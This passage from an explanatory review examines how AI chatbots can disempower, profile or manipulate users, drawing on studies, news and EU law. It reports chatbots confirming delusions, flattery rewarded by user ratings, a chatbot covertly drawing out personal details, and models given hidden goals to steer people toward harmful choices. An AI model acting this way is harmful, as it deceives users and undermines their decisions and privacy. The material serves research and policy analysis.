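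To study this, they generated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. The researchers designed the test to bring out such conflicts, so these figures don't measure how often real assistants would cause them. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and on the same grids the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective.

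If an assistant's goal were to maximize the sum of everyone's power, it could take power from one person whenever another gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead give each person a score of −2^(−W), where W is the person's power in bits, and add the scores. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the total score is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The assistant could raise one person to 3 bits by reducing the other to 0. The total number of bits would rise from 2 to 3, but the score would fall to −0.125 − 1 = −1.125, so the assistant would leave things as they are. No gain for the first person, however large, could make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options.

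This rule protects people with little power, provided the system recognises everyone it affects. Getting companies to adopt it would be harder, because people who pay for a personal assistant usually expect it to put them first.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

These experiments used small artificial worlds or narrow tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The study does not measure empowerment in bits.

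A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written.

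| What is at risk | A severe case | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

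The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations.

Users often invited the behaviour. Some asked repeatedly whether they were being followed, and the chatbot confirmed increasingly elaborate theories of persecution. Others asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and later said the message wasn't really them. A chatbot can therefore weaken someone's control over their life by doing what they ask. Asking for such help isn't necessarily disempowering, though, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people can reasonably defer to someone else.

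In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted or made value judgments against their own values, since those signs often included regret.

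Sharma and colleagues then tested one of Anthropic's models of human approval on 360 invented prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot. Choosing the answers the model scored highest made little difference to how often they were disempowering. So although its scores didn't favour such answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, training a chatbot on those scores wouldn't reliably remove them.

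The frequencies are rough estimates. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also analysed each conversation separately, so it would have missed harm that showed up later. It covers only one company's chatbot, and because it had no comparison group, it can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

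### When a system shapes what people want

Empowerment measures what people can do, so it may miss changes in what they want. Suppose Alice can order any of eight meals, and her assistant persuades her to want the burger every night. She could still order any of the eight, so she still has 3 bits of empowerment. If she used to vary her meals, her effective empowerment would fall to 0, which would show the change. But it would fall just as far if she had found a favourite meal by herself. And if the assistant moved her from eight healthy meals to eight kinds of fast food, chosen equally often, her effective empowerment would stay at 3 bits.

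*Agency engineering*, an essay on AI and free will, makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that people's conscious reasoning mostly decides how to pursue their goals, while culture, status and group loyalty do much to determine those goals. It cites research in which people supported policies they would normally oppose after hearing that their own political side backed them. Even an AI system that carried out people's intentions perfectly would affect the culture that forms those intentions. If people later approved of its solution to a social problem, they might be unable to tell whether the solution was good or the system had changed their standards.

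One commenter on the essay replied that a truly aligned system would protect people from such influence, and that the danger comes from systems that only seem aligned. The author answered that nobody understands how intentions form well enough to say what such a system should protect. The essay proposes fixing certain rights in advance, but another commenter doubted that anyone could write such complicated rules correctly.

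The objection is stronger against systems that serve people's current intentions than against those that maximise empowerment. If a system's score doesn't depend on what Alice wants, changing her mind won't raise that score. The system could still change her mind by accident, like the news service with a path-specific objective.

Some versions of the goal reward influence. Effective empowerment is higher when people behave less predictably, so a system could raise it by unsettling someone who was happy with their habits. Heitzig and Potham admit that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them worse at achieving their goals. They suggest a penalty for any gap between people's predictions of how others will behave and the system's own predictions. This penalty would discourage lies about other people but not about anything else.

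Sharma and colleagues' definition handles manipulation better, because it doesn't count people as empowered when they act on values that aren't their own. But an assistant can apply this definition only if it knows what the user's own values are. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, or remember what each user values. A record of someone's deepest values would help an assistant notice when that person was drifting away from them, but it would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate that person. Keeping such a record would give up much of the privacy that made empowerment attractive as a goal.

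## The case for limiting data and uses instead of goals

A record of Alice's deepest values can protect her or help someone manipulate her, depending on who uses it and for what. Some people would therefore restrict what data companies may collect about people, what they may infer from it and what they may do with the results, whatever goal the system has.

Supporters of this position see little wrong with modelling people in itself. Psychologists want models like Centaur for research, a timely medical prediction can prevent an illness, and an assistant that remembers its user is vegetarian suggests better recipes. Outsiders have no reliable way to check an AI system's goal, whereas a regulator can inspect a database, read a contract or order a company to delete a file. Rules on use also still apply when a system has no goal to correct. For example, a law could forbid an advertiser to act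 on answers from an honest predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues are designing.

### Disclosure and inference

Attribute inference means using data that a person disclosed to deduce facts that they did not. For example, a company might work out from Alice's questions to its chatbot that she has depression, even though she never said so.

A made-up example shows how little information this takes. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have depression. In a given month, 60% of them ask why they keep waking before dawn, and so do 5% of the other users. That makes 60 people with depression and 45 without, so a user who asks has a 57% chance of having it. Now suppose that a question about loss of appetite has the same rates, and that within each group, people who ask one question are no more or less likely to ask the other. About 36 people with depression and two without will ask both,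 so two ordinary questions raise the probability that a user has depression from 10% to 94%.

Alice agreed to let the company read her questions, but her consent doesn't cover this conclusion. Neither question mentions depression, and the company reaches its answer by combining them with what it knows about other users, which she can't see. She also can't foresee what her questions will reveal, because a better model may draw new conclusions from them next year. And about 6% of the people the company labels as depressed are not, and they may lose a job or an insurance offer because of the error.

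According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of personal information violates privacy when it goes beyond the social context the information was meant for. For example, a patient's symptoms can properly go to a doctor but not to the patient's employer. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, apply the theory to chatbots, whose users often assume that what they type stays within one conversation. The theory also counters the common defence that users volunteered the information, since they gave it to get an answer, not to fill in a profile.

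### What models can work out from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), from ETH Zurich, was the first comprehensive study of how language models infer personal attributes from text. In one example, someone complained online about getting stuck at a junction on their commute, waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 deduced that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

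The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours working out eight attributes by hand, including age, income and place of birth. The best of nine language models agreed with the human labels 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% of the time when given three guesses. It took a small fraction of the time and about a hundredth of the cost. The lower cost may matter more than the accuracy, because a stalker or a political campaign could always have paid someone to read one person's posts, but a model makes it affordable to read everyone's.

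However, the 85% figure covers only attributes that a careful human reader could also have worked out. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, but the researchers could find only 1,184, with income for just 53 people. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right.

Staab and colleagues also removed personal details with commercial anonymisation tools before the models saw the text. The models could still infer many attributes from regional slang and other small clues. In another test, a chatbot with a friendly public role had hidden instructions to find out about the simulated users it was talking to. It steered the conversation towards harmless-looking questions whose answers revealed the information.

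In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) checked a model's guesses about people against those people's own answers. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves in such terms, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of what it needed to guess country and gender. Some of these guesses were probably easy, since the language someone writes in can narrow down their country.

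The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, people who wrote fluent English as Americans and people with contemporary interests as young. It misclassified half of the women as men, got the country wrong for half of the Pakistanis and identified nobody aged 45 or over as being that old. A company that relied on such a model would expose personal details of the users who fit these stereotypes and misrepresent the rest.

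Zaman and Garimella could compare chats with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats were better for inferring age, education and how someone votes. A company that holds both would therefore know more than it could learn from either alone.

### Inferring personality

Knowing someone's personality might help a manipulator choose which kind of appeal to use on them. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) tested how much ordinary chats reveal about personality. They gathered 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain, who also took a standard personality test. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort users into three classes on each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness,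 neuroticism and openness.

The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Its best-documented result is for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. This gain is relative, so if the baseline was one in three, as it would be for guesses among three equally common classes, the model was right about 48% of the time. Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, a Polish news report, gives accuracies from 35.0%, which is hardly better than chance, to 61.8%, depending on the data.

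News reports differ on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, names agreeableness and emotional stability, while Infobae's *¿La inteligencia artificial puede deducir la personalidad de los usuarios* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is low neuroticism, so they differ only on the other trait. They may be using different measures, since a model can have high accuracy on a trait only because most people fall into the same class. In both reports, longer chat histories made the predictions better.

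Earlier work suggests that a chatbot infers personality much better when instructed to draw it out. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), ChatGPT's estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with users' own test scores when it had such instructions, and 0.13 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The first figure accounts for about 19% of the variation in those scores, and the second for less than 2%. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three newer models on 555 interviews about people's recent experiences and stressed that the models' ability was limited.

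So models seem to infer facts such as gender and country much better than personality. That is somewhat reassuring for an individual but less so for a society, because a campaign that contacts millions of people can benefit from guesses only slightly better than chance. RoBERTa is also far weaker than current chatbots, so the ETH result may understate what the companies that run those chatbots could do.

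### What chatbots remember

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users between conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had kept on 65 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. The user's message had included a request to remember or forget something in only 4% of cases. The researchers found psychological information in 52% of the notes, such as that a named user fears failure, particularly over big career decisions.

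OpenAI's documentation allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, so the 96% of notes that users hadn't asked for didn't in themselves break its policy. But the policy also said that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, unless the user asked. About 7% of the notes, or roughly 140, contained information in categories that European law specially protects. Users made only 84 requests in the whole collection, so even if all of them concerned sensitive facts, dozens of sensitive notes were saved without a request. These numbers are approximate because the researchers searched for requests by keyword and used GPT-4o to classify the notes.

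Zaman and Hoque studied health information in the same 1,057 histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model judged that 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. When ChatGPT turned such conversations into notes, it tended to record a passing symptom as a lasting condition. If someone mentioned a forgetful week, ChatGPT might record a memory problem and treat them as having one for years.

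The notes can also go beyond what people said. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes how ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after they asked for similar bands. That guess is harmless, but a system could in the same way record that someone has a disease because they asked about it.

OpenAI has changed the system since researchers collected most of this data. According to InternetUA, it introduced a more advanced memory in January 2026, and users can still switch memory off. Zaman and Hoque quote a later OpenAI announcement of "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. OpenAI says this saves people from repeating themselves, and many will welcome it. But dreaming makes inference about users a routine part of the product, so asking what a user told the chatbot to remember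 is no longer enough.

### Advertising

Companies have begun to use conversations with AI assistants to choose ads. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to target ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised not to sell conversations or show them to advertisers, but said it could match ads to the topic of a conversation and, if the user allowed personalisation, to past chats. That month, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of ads.

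These promises mostly limit disclosure. An advertiser doesn't need to read Alice's chats if the chatbot company will infer what she is likely to buy and show her the ad. Leaving out health conversations helps only if the company also avoids inferring illness from other conversations. In the made-up example, a system that excluded every message about depression would still have had both questions that revealed the depression.

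### Thorsten-4

Some firms sell psychological inference. On 12 November 2026, the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), businesses can give the model interview transcripts, emails or customers' chats, and it returns a profile of the person and a simulation of how they might respond in different situations. The company says the model assesses 50 traits, including how people make decisions and respond to stress.

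Millionways claims 90% predictive accuracy for its model, Thorsten-4. The company says it checked the model against established psychological tests and people's later behaviour, but the figure means little unless we know what the model predicted and how often a simple guess would be right. If 90 out of 100 customers renew a contract, a program that always predicts renewal is 90% accurate without having learned anything about them. MoveTheNeedle.news contrasts the claim with a review of studies covering more than 85,000 people, in which counts of different types of words explained only about 5% of the variation in personality. Thorsten-4 may do better than word counts, but showing that would require an independent test on new people.

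The product also shows that a firm can use data for purposes far from those its customers agreed to. Customers who agree to a recorded call "for quality assurance" are unlikely to expect the firm to infer their motives from it. A salesperson who learns that a customer is worried about a product could explain it more clearly or use the worry to press for a quick decision. The prediction is the same in both cases, so limiting its accuracy would not distinguish between them, but a rule on its use might.

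### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The best known of these bans, in Article 5, covers manipulation, and an authority enforcing it would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
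3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires that the system materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't require any particular technique. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

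The Act covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape the first ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. This matters for systems that learn from their rewards to manipulate people. But according to the Act's introduction, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

The first ban might be hard to apply to a case like that of Dora, the simulated user with a lottery addiction. If a chatbot told a real person in her position that stealing was only borrowing against future winnings, the statement would be deceptive and the theft would do obvious harm. But Dora was thinking of stealing before she asked, so the company could argue that she would have done it anyway. The second ban might fit better if a court counted her addiction as a disability or her lack of money as an economic situation. But the chatbots that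 Williams and colleagues trained also picked out people who were merely gullible, and the second ban doesn't list gullibility.

A different problem with milder harms is that they may not count as significant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot took their side became less willing to apologise. The experiment compared groups, so it is good evidence that the chatbot changed what people intended to do. But a missed apology would hardly qualify as significant harm, even if flattery caused millions of them.

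The Act has stricter rules for some uses of inferred traits. It bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the European Commission's guidelines allow systems to infer emotions from written text alone. A recruiter could therefore use a system to infer that a candidate was anxious from a transcript of what she said, but not from her voice. This distinction makes sense as a response to unreliable face-reading technology, but much less sense if the worry is that an employer will know what a candidate feels.

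Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk under the Act. Its makers and users will have to meet requirements on transparency and human oversight from 2 December 2027. So a recruiter could use Thorsten-4 for more than a year before those requirements apply.

### Rules on profiling

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers inference more directly. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health, interests and behaviour. A company needs a legal basis to profile people, and may not use their data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Using sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, requires explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions. People can ask for a copy of their data, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company has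 to stop.

These rules come close to what supporters of this position want, but they leave gaps. Consent is only one legal basis for using personal data. A company may also rely on its "legitimate interests" if people's rights don't outweigh them, and whether they do is open to dispute. The GDPR's strongest protection against automated decisions applies only to those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A chatbot that uses a profile to choose its tone doesn't clearly make such a decision, even if the tone changes what the person does. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that privacy law pays too little attention to inferred data in general.

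The right to a copy has already proved useful. Participants in a study by Dash and colleagues used it to obtain the ChatGPT histories they donated, which let the researchers compare OpenAI's stated policy with what its product did.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Developers also set their own limits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The company has added a level for harmful manipulation, which *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes as exploratory. This level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind based its tests for this capability on experiments with more than 10,000 people, and has used such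 tests on its Gemini 3 Pro model.

King distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, from persuasion that uses facts and evidence and serves people's own interests. An advantage of the threshold over Article 5 is that the company can test for a dangerous ability before anyone has suffered from it. But a threshold for severe harm does little about slight influence on large numbers of people, and because it is framed around misuse, it doesn't address what the developer's own training rewards. The threshold is also a voluntary commitment, and the company that made it decides whether a model has reached it.

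### Can anyone enforce these limits?

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so a regulator can't watch them the way it can watch a television advertisement. Dash and colleagues had to rely on 80 volunteers. An authority with the power to demand millions of chats could learn more, but only by reading them, which would itself invade people's privacy. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations suggests a way to avoid this, by having a model count worrying conversations without any person reading most of them. But the company was checking its own product, and an outside auditor would need similar access for the results to be very convincing. Auditors could also pose as users, but Williams and colleagues' chatbots behaved well towards everyone except the few they could exploit, so the auditors would need to know which users to imitate.

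It would be even harder to show that a chatbot harmed a particular person. Someone who leaves a partner after a month of conversations with a chatbot might have left anyway. A trial with a comparison group could show that a system makes such decisions more common, and a ban that covers harm "reasonably likely" to occur lets an authority use such evidence. But trials need many people when effects are small, and a company can release a new version before the trial of the old one has finished.

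Defenders of limits on data can reply that enforcing them doesn't require proof of harm. It is easier to show that a company kept psychological notes it had promised not to keep than to show how the notes affected anyone. This is a good reason to prefer strict limits on collection and inference to bans that depend on consequences. But such limits also block harmless uses. A rule against inferring depression would stop an insurer from inferring that Alice is depressed and using it against her, and would also stop a chatbot from noticing that she needs help.

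The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that it leaves the reward for influence in place. Suppose a news service may not store anything about individual readers. It can still show each of ten versions of a headline to 10,000 people and keep the one that gets the most clicks, without profiling anyone. If it does this every day, it will keep selecting whatever gets the most clicks, including headlines that make readers angrier and more likely to click on the next one. The GPT-4o update didn't require profiles either, because thumbs-up ratings could reward flattery on average without any other data about the people who gave them.

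Rules on data use could also cover training. A law might forbid companies to train on users' reactions, or to choose between versions of a product by how long people keep using it. Bengio and colleagues' design for an honest predictor already includes a similar restriction. Such a rule would limit what companies do with data and also change what training rewards, so regulating data and regulating goals partly overlap. It would also deprive developers of useful feedback, since a thumbs-down often points to a real mistake.

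### Keeping data on the user's device

One technical safeguard is to keep personal information from reaching the company. Geekweek reports that the ETH researchers want tools that detect and remove identifying and sensitive details before a message reaches the AI model. Results from Staab and colleagues and from Zaman and Garimella suggest that removing these details isn't enough to prevent inference, because the rest of the text still contains enough clues.

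Dash and colleagues go further with a tool that predicts what a chatbot might infer about the user from a question, warns them and suggests another wording. For example, someone with diabetes could ask what travellers with diabetes should pack, without saying that they have it. More than 94% of the rewritten questions avoided linking the sensitive fact to the user while staying close to the original meaning. But the researchers tested the tool against their own imitation of ChatGPT's memory, whose notes only roughly matched the real ones. A company that wanted to know could also infer that the user has diabetes, since people who ask about it often do.

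Running the whole assistant on users' own phones or computers would protect them better. The company would have no chats to use for profiling them or selling ads. It would also have no record of their reactions to train the next version on, which would remove some of the reward for influence. But the assistant would keep any habits it had already learned. Models that fit on a phone are also weaker than the ones companies run in data centres, so people who want the best answers would still have to send their questions to a company.

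### Showing people their profiles

Another reply is to let people see what a system has concluded about them. ChatGPT users can already review and delete saved memories, which gives them more control than they have over most advertising profiles. But saved memories don't show everything a company can infer. If it keeps the chats, it can work out a trait from them whenever it wants, without saving the result.

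A more useful profile would include inferences and explain how the company uses them. Alice might read that the system inferred she is probably depressed, so it showed her an advertisement for a sleep aid. She could then object to that use even if the inference was right. If it was wrong, the simplest way to correct it would be to disclose the truth, which she might not want to do. Similarly, a Pakistani woman whom a model has classified as an American man would have to tell the company who she is or accept being misclassified.

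None of these measures stops a company from influencing people it knows nothing about. How much they reduce manipulation therefore depends on how much influence a system loses when it can't tailor its message. If a message written for everyone works nearly as well on Alice as one written for her, limits on personal data will protect her privacy but do little to prevent manipulation.

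## Does knowing more about a person make influence stronger?

Supporters of the different positions disagree about how dangerous a detailed model of an individual is. Kumar and Garrabrant and the supporters of data limits expect that a system that knows less about a person will find it harder to manipulate them, while assistance games and welfare goals require systems to learn a great deal about each person. Removing detailed models of individuals does little for safety if they add little to a system's influence. But if they add a lot, an assistant that learns intimate facts to help someone also becomes much better at manipulating them.

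General persuasive skill, tailoring to the individual and the tendency to attempt manipulation are different things, though discussions of this question often fail to separate them. A salesperson may be good with every customer, do even better with one whose diary they have read, and refuse to deceive any of them. Only tailoring depends on facts about the individual, so evidence that chatbots are persuasive, or that they often use manipulative tactics, doesn't show that limiting personal data would reduce their influence.

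### Steering players in simple games

An early and direct test of modelling followed by steering didn't involve conversation at all. In 2020, Dezfouli and colleagues at Data61, the digital arm of the Australian science agency CSIRO, trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system to exploit what the first had learned. Whittle (2021), in *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour*, describes three experiments with human players:

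- **Boxes.** Players clicked on red or blue boxes to win pretend money, and the system tried to guide them to a particular choice. It succeeded about 70% of the time, whereas someone clicking at random would make that choice half the time.
- **Symbols.** Players had to press a button when they saw one symbol, such as an orange triangle, and hold back when they saw another. By arranging the order of the symbols, the system got them to make almost 25% more mistakes.
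- **Investments.** Players gave money to the system, saw how much it returned and decided how much to invest in the next round. In one version the system tried to end up with as much money as possible, and in the other it aimed for a fair split. It did very well at both.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues later used a similar design in their recommender experiment, but the people in these games were real. The system influenced them only through what it showed or paid them, not by arguing, so the games resemble a news feed more than a conversation would. The investment game also shows that the effect on people depends heavily on the objective, since the same method served both a greedy goal and a fair one.

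Whittle, who was Data61's director, calls the situations limited and unrealistic. The results also don't separate what the system had learned about players in general from what it learned about the individual player. They therefore show that a model of human behavior can be enough to steer people, but not that a detailed profile would make the steering stronger.

### A debate trial and its correction

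Language models made it easy to write a different message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write short messages about products and political topics to match people's psychological profiles. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of tailoring in conversation, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 Americans to debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition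 from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal facts. GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, so it was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but neither result was clearly different from no effect.

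Testing whether the six facts made a difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts directly to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, however, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. After the correction, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). By the same conversion as before, tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The trial is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none, and it no longer supports the claim that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

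### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger set of experiments that could measure small effects. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change the person's mind about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

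The researchers tried three ways of tailoring replies to a person. The simplest gave the model the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Another trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine other facts, such as age and political party. The third used a separate model, trained on the same personal data, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across the three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method ever added more than 1 point. The table compares this with other changes.

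| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model of persuasion, for open models | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

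The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, and tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of that. Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences.

One of the larger gains in influence came from a model of people in general rather than of specific individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each one would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, which their developers had already trained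 extensively.

This result weakens the case for preventing manipulation by restricting personal data. A campaign could build such a model from volunteers' reactions and use it on Alice without knowing anything about her. The result fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view better, since they also worried about systems that understand people in general. But it can't show how persuasive a system would be without any model of people, because every language model tested had learned from human text.

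The amount of information in a conversation best explained how persuasive it was. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The claims became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

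### Chatbots against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends so much on information, a chatbot should be able to persuade more effectively than people who are much better at reading their audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed a British policy by text and were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information.

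| Human persuaders | AI's lead on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after practising against the AI system that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words and made it spend a minute and a half on each, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

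Human persuaders gained nothing by relying on what they could learn about their partner. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The final experiment measured action by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional whose firm had raised money for that charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the professionals raised it by 7 pence.

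These effects are large for one conversation, but they mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A politician who wanted to change opinions lastingly would therefore need repeated conversations, and a personal assistant has far more opportunity for those than a campaign chatbot.

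### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

Nobody in those trials tried to trick people into harming themselves. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, but used imaginary situations to protect their 233 participants. Each person considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

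One chatbot was meant to help, a second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. In the purchasing scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42% with both manipulative chatbots and 13% with the helpful one. More than three-quarters of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot still called it helpful.

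This trial doesn't test tailoring, because all three chatbots had each participant's personality scores. They differed in their goals. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option, which casts some doubt on Skladany's plan to keep behavioural science out of training data. But GPT-4o had presumably learned many such tactics already, so the result doesn't show how well a model that had never encountered them would manipulate people.

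Google DeepMind studied whether a model is more successful when it uses more manipulative tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

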